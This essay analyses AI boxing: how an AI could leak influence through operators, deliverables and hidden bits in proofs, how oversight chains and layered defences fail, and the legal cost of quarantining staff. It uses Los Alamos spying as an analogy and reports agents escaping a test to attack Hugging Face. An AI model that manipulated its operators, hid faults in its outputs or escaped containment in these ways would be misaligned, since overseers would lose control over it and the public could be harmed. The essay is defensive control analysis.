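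Rotation on this scale works against two of the keepers' other aims. Cohen hopes that operators will improve with practice, but a person who works one week in 44 will learn slowly. Rotation also means that dozens of people leave knowing the AI's answers, compared with only a few from a small permanent team.

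## Why the leak moves instead of closing

A large rota sends more people home with the AI's answers than a small permanent team, but even the smallest team has to send out what the facility exists to produce, such as an answer, a design or a report. The AI is needed only if what it writes affects that product, so the product carries some information about the AI's words out of the facility. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a survey of the arguments against boxing, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who calls a box that leaks nothing "impossible, or at least pointless".

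Putting operators inside the boundary can't stop information from getting out. It only delays the leak until a person or document leaves, so the information crosses the boundary at the door instead of at the screen.

### What operators can throw away

A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what operators can do with the AI's words. Let X be the text the AI wrote, Y what the operators know after reading it, and Z the deliverable. If the AI's text affects the deliverable only through the operators, then

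I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y),

where I is the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Operators can lose information about the AI's text by summarising it, but they cannot gain any. They might cut a forty-page pump design of 60,000 bits to one page of 1,500 bits, or to a one-bit verdict on whether to build the pump. They can also add facts of their own, such as the price of steel, but those reveal nothing more about what the AI wrote.

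The inequality limits how much information the deliverable contains, but not how much harm it can do. Suppose the AI has specified a pump seal that will fail after a year. The operators' one-page summary has a fortieth of the original information, but it still includes the seal because the pump needs one. It leaves out the three pages of chemistry that might have let an engineer spot the problem.

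No general procedure can certify that what remains is harmless. *On Controllability of AI* reports a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. The proof uses a program that runs another program and does harm if that program ever finishes. A procedure that could always predict harm could therefore also determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved no procedure can do.

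The proof covers only procedures that must handle every program. Keepers can accept only the kinds of deliverable they know how to test, such as a pump, but those tests might still miss something.

### Six operators and one door

Suppose six operators each spend eight hours a day with the AI, every day of the year. If they go home each evening, the facility has 6 × 365 = 2,190 exits a year. If they stay for 14 days at a time, it has about 156. In general, a facility with n posts and stays of T days has 365n/T exits a year. The table assumes that operators memorise at most two bits per second, and that the facility has at most 2,190 hours a year available for exit checks.

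| | Home every evening | 14-day spells |
|---|---|---|
| Exits a year | 2,190 | about 156 |
| Hours of contact a year | 17,520 | 17,520 |
| Most that operators could memorise in a year | 126 million bits | 126 million bits |
| Most that one operator could carry out at one exit | 57,600 bits | 806,400 bits |
| Time available to check each exit | 1 hour | 14 hours |

Longer spells make each check more thorough. They also slow down anyone who steals a little at a time, since a thief who needs fifty trips would take almost two years instead of fifty days. Other people get longer to examine the AI's output, because an operator leaves an average of six and a half days later than if they went home after each session. By then, the operator will have forgotten some of what they learned early in the spell.

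However, the extra delay falls from 13 days for a message from the first day to none for one from the last, so an AI that knew the schedule could save its best argument for the final session. Keepers could end contact four days before each release, but they would then need an average of 8.4 people in residence to keep six at work, and the number of exits would rise to about 219.

Longer spells do not by themselves reduce the AI's influence on operators. If each daily session has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving an operator with a harmful false belief, this will happen about 2.2 times a year under either schedule. Checks that catch 20 per cent of these cases let through about 1.75 a year, and checks that catch half let through 1.1, so the whole benefit comes from the better checks. If a belief leaves no sign that a screener can detect, 14 hours of questioning will be no more effective than one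 hour.

### The new crossing points

People who live inside a boundary need support, and each kind of support opens another route across it.

| Who or what crosses | Why the facility needs it | What else may cross |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement operators | Each spell ends and somebody has to take over | Opinions from the outgoing team; outside news that the AI can use |
| Medical staff | A sick operator can't wait for the next scheduled exit | Bedside conversation; a patient who leaves unchecked |
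| Supply and repair staff | Operators need food, and equipment breaks | Notes and devices, in either direction |
| Screeners | Somebody has to question operators and read transcripts | The AI's arguments, in the screeners' memories |
| Supervisors | Somebody has to set the next task | Advice from operators whom the AI has influenced |
| The deliverable | The facility exists to send it out | Any fault the AI has hidden in it |

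Keepers can narrow several of these routes. Most deliveries can come through a hatch, and a doctor can live on site. Replacement operators are harder to manage because they need a briefing. An outgoing operator who has come to trust the AI will probably pass that trust on, so a new operator may arrive at the first session already half persuaded.

Isolation, exit controls and quarantine cannot close every route out of a facility while it stays open. If operators are watched too closely for an AI to affect the outside world through them, it can try to do so through the design they will send out anyway.

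A boundary may also have gaps that nobody planned. At wartime Los Alamos, where the United States built the first atomic bombs, one man found a hole in the fence. In his account, quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory, he kept leaving by the gate and returning through the hole until the sergeant on duty realised he had come out repeatedly without ever going in. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked their way out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Confining staff would not have affected that attack because the agents crossed the boundary over a network.

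### Who checks the checkers

Screeners who read the AI's transcripts need checking as much as the operators do. The same is true of the people who check the screeners, and so on. Turchin describes a similar regress for mathematical proofs that an AI is safe. Such a proof is only useful if it is correct, and showing that it is correct requires another proof.

Checking the checkers need not take many people. If one checker can handle three people, six operators need two screeners, and the screeners need one supervisor, for nine people in all. But nobody checks the supervisor, and an AI that could influence everyone below the supervisor would have influenced the facility's final decision.

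The chain of oversight could reasonably end with a supervisor who never sees the AI's words. Each screener could send the supervisor only "pass" or "hold", after a fixed delay. With two screeners, the supervisor would receive two bits, which is too little for the AI to make an argument. The AI could still get a bad design through by deceiving both screeners, but it could not persuade the supervisor to change the rules.

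The chain can also end in a test that does not depend on anyone's opinion. If engineers run the pump for a thousand hours and measure the flow, the AI's eloquence cannot change the result. The engineers have to choose the test themselves, because an AI that knew the test lasted a thousand hours could design a seal that fails after two thousand.

Where no such test exists, keepers can compare the cost of another checker with the loss it would prevent. Suppose a bad deliverable would cost $10 million, each checker misses one bad deliverable in ten, and their mistakes are independent. For every bad deliverable, a third checker reduces the expected loss from $100,000 to $10,000, and a fourth reduces it from $10,000 to $1,000. If a checker costs $50,000, the third is worth paying for and the fourth is not. If the checkers share a weakness, the later ones are worth less. And if the possible loss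 is a catastrophe with no meaningful price, this comparison never shows when to stop adding checkers, which is a good reason not to ask the AI for that kind of deliverable.

### Los Alamos

Los Alamos is a useful test of this argument because it confined thousands of people to protect a secret and its leaks are now well documented. The US Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes a nine-and-a-half-foot fence around the technical area, with barbed wire, alarms and 159 floodlights. A second fence enclosed the whole community. Military police guarded the entrances, and everyone needed a pass.

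From December 1943, censors read all private mail. The Nuclear Museum says residents had to post their letters unsealed and could not mention their colleagues' names or professions, the number of people on site, or any detail of their work. Security staff also reviewed telegrams and listened to some long-distance calls. At first, residents could leave the area only in emergencies. In autumn 1944 the Army began allowing local trips, but not to Santa Fe or Albuquerque, and it stationed security men in nearby towns.

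On 2 June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs went to Santa Fe and met Harry Gold, a courier for Soviet intelligence. According to *Trade of 'Blackest' Secrets Began in '45* (Fleck, 1999), Gold went to Albuquerque the next day, where the machinist David Greenglass gave him a rough drawing of an atomic bomb. Fuchs and Greenglass both broke the Army's travel limits, unless the Army had lifted them by then. Censors could have read every letter from Los Alamos without learning about either meeting.

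*Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, says that Gold received both papers and spoken information from Fuchs. A thorough search at the gate might have found the papers. It might also have stopped Sanford Simons, a scientist who was not a spy but left after the war with a small sample of plutonium as a souvenir. No search could have found what Fuchs told Gold from memory.

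At least two other people at the laboratory spied. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995) reports that the young physicist Theodore Hall contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944, and that he, Fuchs and Greenglass did not know about one another. Another spy was Oscar Seborer, an Army technician. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) reports that the first sign of his spying to reach the FBI was a conversation with an informant in 1954, eight years after he left Los Alamos. The public did not learn of it for decades.

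Night patrols at Los Alamos confiscated about thirty documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock away. Across the whole bomb project, security officers caught some 1,500 minor offenders while the spies Fuchs, Greenglass and Hall went unsuspected, according to *AHF*, an Atomic Heritage Foundation article in the Los Alamos Daily Post. A keeper who judged an AI box by the number of violations caught could likewise overlook the most serious leaks.

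Vetting failed at the highest level. The British government certified that Fuchs could be trusted, and the Americans accepted this "without further inquiry", in the words of the Joint Committee. Limiting what each worker knew worked little better. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, held a weekly talk to keep his scientists informed, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, allowed it only if technicians stayed away. That rule should have excluded Greenglass, but his testimony indicates he learned far more than his job required.

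The controls had some success. No German or Japanese spy got into the project, and the fences and censors may have kept the Soviet spies from sending more than they did. The laboratory was never a full lock-in, since residents could make trips out, and a stricter rule would have prevented the meetings of June 1945. But Fuchs left Los Alamos for Britain in June 1946, when the bomb design would still have been useful, so holding him until then would have delayed his delivery of it by about a year.

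When a leak is going to happen anyway, confinement can still delay it, and a year's delay would have been valuable in the case of the atomic bomb. The Department of Energy estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months, and the bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1949 had almost the same design as the first American one.

Investigators caught Fuchs largely because American codebreakers had read Soviet cables. An AI box may produce no such messages to intercept, because an influenced operator need not report to anyone. The spies also knew they were spying, and most had volunteered out of political conviction. An operator unknowingly carrying out a flawed design would have no secret meetings to hide.

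### Alice

Operators can spread harm without betraying anyone, which is the basis of a broader objection to boxing. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice. Its keepers hope to get miraculous new technology through her. To build something no human could have invented, Alice has to carry out many steps she doesn't understand, so the AI can act in the physical world through her.

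An AI that cannot affect the world is "safe but useless", and its keepers lose that safety once they act on what it tells them. This is true even if Alice is incorruptible, because she could keep a promise never to release the AI and still build exactly what it has designed. The supplement does claim that a clever enough AI could manipulate her, but the argument does not depend on this.

Quarantining Alice does not answer the objection that the AI can act on the world through people. Her keepers can hold her for a month, search her and forbid her to speak, but if they then build the machine whose design she brought out, the AI has acted through them as well as through Alice.

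The argument is strongest when nobody can check the result except by trusting the AI. The supplement compares this with trying to understand a machine from an alien race that has good reason to trick its users. The argument is much weaker when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose Alice asks for the two prime factors of a 600-digit number. Finding them may be beyond any human, but a simple program can multiply them and compare the result with the original number, so she can use the answer without trusting the AI.

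Checkable answers can still carry hidden messages. If a theorem has 1,024 equally good proofs, the AI's choice among them can carry ten bits. The keepers can have a program check the proof and release only the verdict. That makes the answer safer but less useful, because mathematicians usually want to read the proof. Turchin expects the same trade-off on a larger scale, and thinks a very well isolated AI might be useful only for abstract mathematics.

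Some outputs are both useful and reasonably safe, so the supplement goes too far if it means that using the AI at all requires giving up safety. But people mostly want powerful AI for medicines, machines and plans, which are harder to check than a multiplication.

### Several layers and a limited number of uses

Turchin accepts that containment eventually fails, and argues that keepers can still get some use from a dangerous AI if they ask it few enough questions. If each use has a probability p of disaster, the chance of getting through n uses safely is

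(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 uses, this is about 90 per cent. He thinks many of the hardest problems, such as ageing, may need only a limited number of answers. The limit matters because the chance falls with each use. If each of the 2,190 sessions a year in the earlier example counts as one use, the facility has about an 80 per cent chance of getting through one year and an 11 per cent chance of getting through ten.

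To make p small, Turchin would combine many imperfect defences, as engineers do in nuclear power stations. If four independent layers each fail one time in ten, all four will fail together one time in 10,000. Even if thirty independent measures each failed 90 per cent of the time, they would all fail together only about 4 per cent of the time.

These figures assume that the four layers fail independently. If in 1 per cent of uses the AI finds a trick that defeats all four at once, the risk per use rises from 0.01 per cent to about 1 per cent, and the chance of surviving 1,000 uses falls from 90 per cent to about 1 in 25,000. Turchin's limit on uses is meant for an AI of roughly human ability, and he considers a far more intelligent one unsafe to run even once. He also worries that a good containment system would encourage its owners to try more dangerous experiments.

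Multiplying the failure rates also assumes that every layer guards against the same failure, but controls on operators often don't. A bag search might catch 90 per cent of smuggled memory cards, but it can't detect that an operator has come to believe something false. Holding people helps if harm appears within a known time or the secret expires, and neither may be true of a hidden fault in a pump. Even in a facility with four controls on its staff, the engineers who test the pump may be the only protection against that fault.

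Counting how often the AI is used can also mislead. Turchin suggests asking a powerful AI to write the program for a narrower AI that searches for life-extending drugs, so that the keepers need to run the powerful one only once. This gives the powerful AI fewer conversations in which to influence an operator. But its output is now a program, which is much harder to check than a list of drugs and may run outside the box for years, even though the keepers recorded only one use.

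## What it costs to make people part of the box

A laboratory that used its AI for two weeks a year could confine its operators for that time and then send them home. One that runs its AI every day has to bring in a new team while the last one is still in quarantine, so it needs many more operators than it has posts.

### Twenty-one people for six posts

Suppose the keepers want k operators on duty at all times. Each operator works a spell of s days, spends q days in quarantine and then takes r days of leave. Only s days of this cycle are duty, so the facility needs

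k(s + q + r) / s

people. With six posts, 14-day spells, 21 days of quarantine and 14 days of leave, that is 6 × 49 / 14 = 21 people. At any time six are on duty, nine are in quarantine and six are on leave.

The table shows how the figures change with the length of quarantine, assuming that operators also live on site during their spells.

| Days of quarantine | People needed | Share of the year on duty | Share of the year confined |
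|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 15 | 40% | 60% |
| 14 | 18 | 33% | 67% |
| 21 | 21 | 29% | 71% |
| 40 | 30 | 21% | 79% |
| 60 | 38 | 16% | 84% |

Screeners who read the AI's transcripts may need the same treatment. Adding two screener posts would bring the total to eight posts and 28 people.

Doubling the spell from 14 to 28 days cuts the staff needed for six posts from 21 to 14, but raises the share of the year each person spends confined from 71 to 78 per cent. If the keepers gave a day's leave for every day of confinement, they would need 30 people with 14-day spells or 21 with 28-day spells.

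At $500,000 a year each, including board and lodging, 21 people would cost $10.5 million a year, which a leading AI company could easily afford. It would be harder to find 21 people who can judge the AI's work and are willing to be locked in five days a week. South Korea's exam setters stay inside for about 40 days, but these operators would spend about 260 days a year away from their families and from anyone outside who might question their judgement.

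The keepers would also have to decide whether to pay operators for their time in quarantine. If they paid only for days on duty, an operator would earn 14 days' wages for 35 days inside. Anyone who thought that reporting a problem might lengthen the quarantine would then have a financial reason not to report it.

### When agreed confinement becomes detention

Operators would presumably sign an agreement before their first period in isolation. In countries bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, that agreement would probably not legally allow the keepers to hold them by force if they changed their minds.

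Article 5 of the Convention protects physical liberty. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a person is deprived of liberty if they are confined in a restricted space for more than a negligible time and have not validly consented to it. To assess confinement, judges consider whether the person can leave, how closely others supervise them, and how much contact they have with other people. A locked quarantine would easily count as confinement, so a case would depend on whether the person had validly consented.

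An operator who consents to confinement at the start may still be deprived of liberty later. The European Court of Human Rights' *The notion of deprivation of liberty* (2025) summarises the case of a woman who agreed to enter a locked ward in a private clinic and later tried several times to escape. The court held that Article 5 applied. It has also applied the article to a patient without legal capacity who asked to leave a psychiatric hospital. Keepers would therefore be unwise to ignore an operator's demand to leave on the ground that the AI had affected the operator's mind.

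Confining someone without their consent is lawful only on one of the six grounds listed in Article 5. One is preventing the spread of infectious diseases, but none covers dangerous ideas or secrets. The court reads the list strictly and does not let a state add to it by arguing that its own interests outweigh the detainee's. Another ground allows detention to secure the fulfilment of an obligation prescribed by law, and a parliament might try to use it by passing a law that obliges operators to complete their quarantine. Judges could well see that as adding a seventh ground.

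*Riera Blume v. Spain* (1999) may be the closest case to an AI quarantine. Suspected members of a sect were kept in a hotel against their will so that a psychologist and a psychiatrist could "de-programme" them. The court held that Article 5 applied, even though the purpose was to undo other people's influence. A private laboratory could not avoid Article 5 by using its own guards, because a state is responsible if it knowingly lets private individuals confine someone.

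States have more freedom to confine soldiers than civilians. The court has held that confining soldiers to their quarters or barracks while off duty is not a deprivation of liberty, but that locking them in a cell day and night is. A government could therefore impose stricter conditions on military operators than a company could on civilians, though perhaps not a sealed ward.

### The mine and the yacht

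Older cases in England and the United States depended on what people had agreed about leaving. The Colliery Guardian's *Law Intelligence* (1914) reports the case of Herd, a miner who refused a job he thought unsafe and asked at about 11 a.m. to leave the pit. The company controlled the only lift and kept him below until 1.30 p.m. The Lord Chancellor accepted that it may have done so to punish him, but the House of Lords still ruled against him. Herd had gone down knowing that the company brought men up at the end of the shift, and he had no right to use the lift before then.

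Florence Whittaker won a similar case in Maine in 1912. The leader of her religious sect had promised to let her leave his yacht, then refused her a boat to go ashore. LexPlug's *Whittaker v. Sandford* reports that the court compared this refusal to turning the key in a locked door. The jury awarded her $1,100, according to PastPaperHero's *Whittaker v. Sandford*.

An operator who has agreed to a 14-day spell is in some ways closer to Herd than to Whittaker. But Herd was kept in a mine for a few hours, and the company had only declined to run a lift when he asked. Keepers who lock a door for three weeks go much further, and the European court's later decisions on consent support the opposite conclusion.

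In the United States, a confined operator would usually sue for false imprisonment. The rules in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Restatement 2d on Torts* require that someone intends to confine a person, that the confinement is complete, and that the person knows about it or is harmed by it. Confinement is not complete if the person knows of a reasonable way out. An operator in BoMAI's sealed room can end the session and leave at any time, so the room does not meet that test. A locked quarantine has no such exit, so the keepers would have to rely on the operator's consent.

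An operator's consent may also cover less than the keepers hope. CALI's *False Imprisonment*, a casebook chapter, includes a case in which a woman agreed to a car ride to a shop and back. When they returned to her parents' house, she opened the car door, but the driver set off again. The court held that a jury could find she had consented only to the original trip. By the same reasoning, an operator who agreed to 21 days of quarantine has not agreed to a 22nd, even if the keepers have just found something worrying in the transcript.

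### Eighty hours in a tent

New Jersey quarantined Kaci Hickox, an American nurse, without her consent when she flew into the state in October 2014 after about a month supervising the treatment of Ebola patients in Sierra Leone. She had no symptoms and tested negative, but state officials held her for 80 hours without a signed order or an explanation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hickox v. Christie*. One thermometer had shown a raised temperature and another a normal one. Her lawyers said she slept in a tent in an unheated parking garage and had no shower, according to WHYY's *New Jersey agrees to new quarantine rules to end Ebola suit*.

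Hickox sued the governor and health officials in 2015, at first seeking at least $250,000, according to Maine Public's *Hickox Drops Claim in Exchange for Quarantine Rules* (2017). A federal judge dismissed her constitutional claims, finding the officials immune because earlier cases had not clearly established that such a quarantine was illegal. He let her false imprisonment claim proceed. That immunity protects public officials, so a private laboratory probably could not rely on it.

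The two sides settled in 2017, apparently without payment. New Jersey agreed to quarantine people for Ebola only when medically necessary and after considering less restrictive measures (CBS News, 2017). Officials must also give each person an order that sets out the medical information and their rights.

An AI laboratory could easily copy the paperwork, but showing that a quarantine was necessary would be much harder, because nobody has the data on harm from AI that doctors have on Ebola. A short hold while colleagues checked a transcript would be easier to justify, since the laboratory could say what they were checking and when they would finish.

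### An operator who wants to leave on day ten

If the keepers cannot force people to stay, an operator may ask to leave halfway through quarantine. The people most eager to go may include those the AI has influenced. Suppose the AI has influenced 10 of 1,000 operators, and half of those 10 leave early, compared with 2 per cent of the others. About 25 people would leave, of whom five had been influenced. The probability of influence would therefore be about 20 per cent for an operator who left early, compared with 1 per cent for operators overall, although most of those who left would just be tired of quarantine.

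The AI's keepers could suspend anything based on an operator's sessions, end the operator's access to the AI and re-examine the transcripts, all without confining the operator. However, these measures would not stop the operator from repeating what the AI had said.

A large bonus for completing the quarantine would put pressure on staff to stay if they lost it by leaving a day early, and courts may ask whether their consent is genuine. In *Buzadji v. Moldova* (2016), a man had asked for house arrest, but the European Court of Human Rights did not treat this as a free choice, because his health was failing and he wanted to get out of jail. Losing a bonus is much less serious than staying in jail, but paying it in daily instalments would still reduce the pressure.

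### Fire, illness and explosives

A door built to hold information in also slows people down in an emergency. After BoMAI's operator blocks the exit laser, the system takes time to disarm the explosives and refill the vacuums. Cohen and colleagues do not say how long this takes, and in a fire even a few minutes could be too long.

An operator who has collapsed cannot block the laser, and nobody outside can see or hear what has happened. Rescuers could not safely break in, because letting air into a near-vacuum would set off the explosives. They would have to wait until the session reached its time limit.

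One remedy would be to end the session automatically unless the operator blocked a second laser every ten minutes. The AI would gain no more from an automatic ending than from a normal exit. This check would help an operator who fainted, but not one whom the AI had persuaded to ignore an illness.

Cohen and colleagues believe the operator would be much safer than a coal miner or an astronaut. That depends mainly on how often the explosives would go off by mistake. If the chance of this is f per session, an operator who works n sessions a year has a yearly risk of about n × f. Suppose, for illustration, that a miner has a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying at work in a year and an astronaut has a 1 in 100 chance of dying on a flight. With 100 sessions a year, the operator would be safer than the miner only if f were below 1 in 500,000, and safer than the astronaut if f were below 1 in 10,000.

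The lower figure would be hard to demonstrate. Engineers could run the room with the explosives disconnected, but they would need about 1.5 million sessions without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that f was below 1 in 500,000. They could instead require several sensors to agree before anything exploded, which would guard against a faulty sensor but not against a worn seal, because that would raise the pressure at all of them. If BoMAI's room had false alarms as often as NASA's lunar laboratory did, one would soon kill someone, although the laboratory's equipment was very different.

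The comparison also ignores a moral difference. A mining company tries to prevent explosions, whereas BoMAI's builders would install a device that kills an employee when it works as designed.

The explosives may not be necessary. If the pressure rose, the computer could end the session, as it does for a normal exit. A message might still get out through the broken wall, but an operator can already carry one out at the end of any session.

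Living quarters also have ordinary emergencies, such as illness and fire. With the 21-day quarantine, 15 people are inside at any time. If each has a 2 per cent chance a year of needing a hospital, the keepers should expect a medical evacuation about every three years. Doors that unlock when a fire alarm sounds would protect the residents, but anyone who wanted to get out could set off the alarm. The keepers could have the doors open into a fenced yard that extends a safe distance from the building.

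### Reporting from inside

Confinement makes it harder for staff to report wrongdoing, including mistreatment by their keepers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has protected some whistleblowers at AI companies since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to METR (2026), the dangers it targets include weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control of an AI, where these could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

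*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits SB 53 with protecting reports made inside a company and requiring employers to post notices of workers' rights, but finds its protections inadequate overall. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026) identifies only two companies, OpenAI and xAI, that were publicly known to meet the law's computing threshold in January 2026. More have probably crossed it since. A report that an AI was manipulating its operators might count as a warning about loss of control, but a complaint that a colleague was being held in quarantine past the agreed date probably would not, although other laws might protect the person who made it.

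In the European Union, staff can report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously to the EU's AI Office through an online tool. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*, written before August 2026, said that EU protection against retaliation would extend to such reports from 2 August.

Operators with no connection to the outside can't use an online reporting tool. Anonymity is also difficult in a team of six, because if only one operator saw a message, the keepers would know who had reported it. The keepers could hardly let operators send out whatever they liked, since an operator whom the AI had persuaded could sincerely report that the AI was being mistreated. That report would carry the AI's argument to an outside official with the power to intervene.

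A short complaint form could reduce this risk. Operators might choose one of 32 standard complaints, such as "exit checks skipped" or "held past release date", and send it directly to a regulator. Each form would carry at most five bits of information, plus whatever its timing revealed. Any complaint would oblige an inspector to visit, and the inspector could check the logs and interview staff without reading the AI's words. The keepers should not be able to block the form, since some complaints would be about them.

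Operators also need to be able to admit mistakes. Suppose an operator suspects that the AI has manipulated them. If they report it, the keepers will add 21 days to their quarantine. If they say nothing, there is a 10 per cent chance that the keepers will find out and add 60 days, so silence adds six days on average. An operator who cares only about getting home will keep quiet. Raising the penalty to 300 days would make reporting the better choice, but it would also frighten people who were unsure whether anything had happened. It would be better to detect more cases and make reporting easier, with full pay during any extra quarantine and no threat of dismissal. Even that may not be enough for someone who fears disgrace, as the Taipei scientist did when he hid his SARS symptoms.

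### Volunteers, pay and submarines

People already accept long confinement for work they consider important. Submarine crews spend weeks or months in a sealed hull with little contact with home, so healthy, trained people can evidently do skilled work in such conditions. But submarine crews go ashore when the voyage ends, while operators who work a 14-day spell followed by a 21-day quarantine would be confined for longer after their work than during it.

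The US Army researcher isolated after the Ebola accident and South Korea's exam setters accepted a period of waiting. But the researcher did this once, and the setters do it for one exam at a time, so neither case suggests that people would live like this for most of the year.

Relying on volunteers makes confinement fairer, but it also affects who takes the job. Some would come for the money and might find the pay hard to give up. Others would come because the AI fascinated them, which could make them worse judges of it. The keepers could accept only people with other good job offers and let them leave the programme without penalty between spells of confinement.

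Whether quarantine is worth its cost depends on how much harm it prevents. A 21-day quarantine requires nine more people than no quarantine, which adds $4.5 million a year at the earlier rate. The six operators in the earlier example would pick up about 2.2 harmful false beliefs a year. If quarantine caught a fifth of them, each one caught would cost about $10 million. That would be worth paying if the belief could lead to a disaster, but not if testing the AI's designs would have caught the same error without quarantine.

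Staff spend far less time confined if the keepers use the AI less. Keeping 15 people inside all year takes 5,475 person-days. A single two-week session with six operators, followed by three weeks of quarantine, takes 210, and each operator would be home after 35 days.
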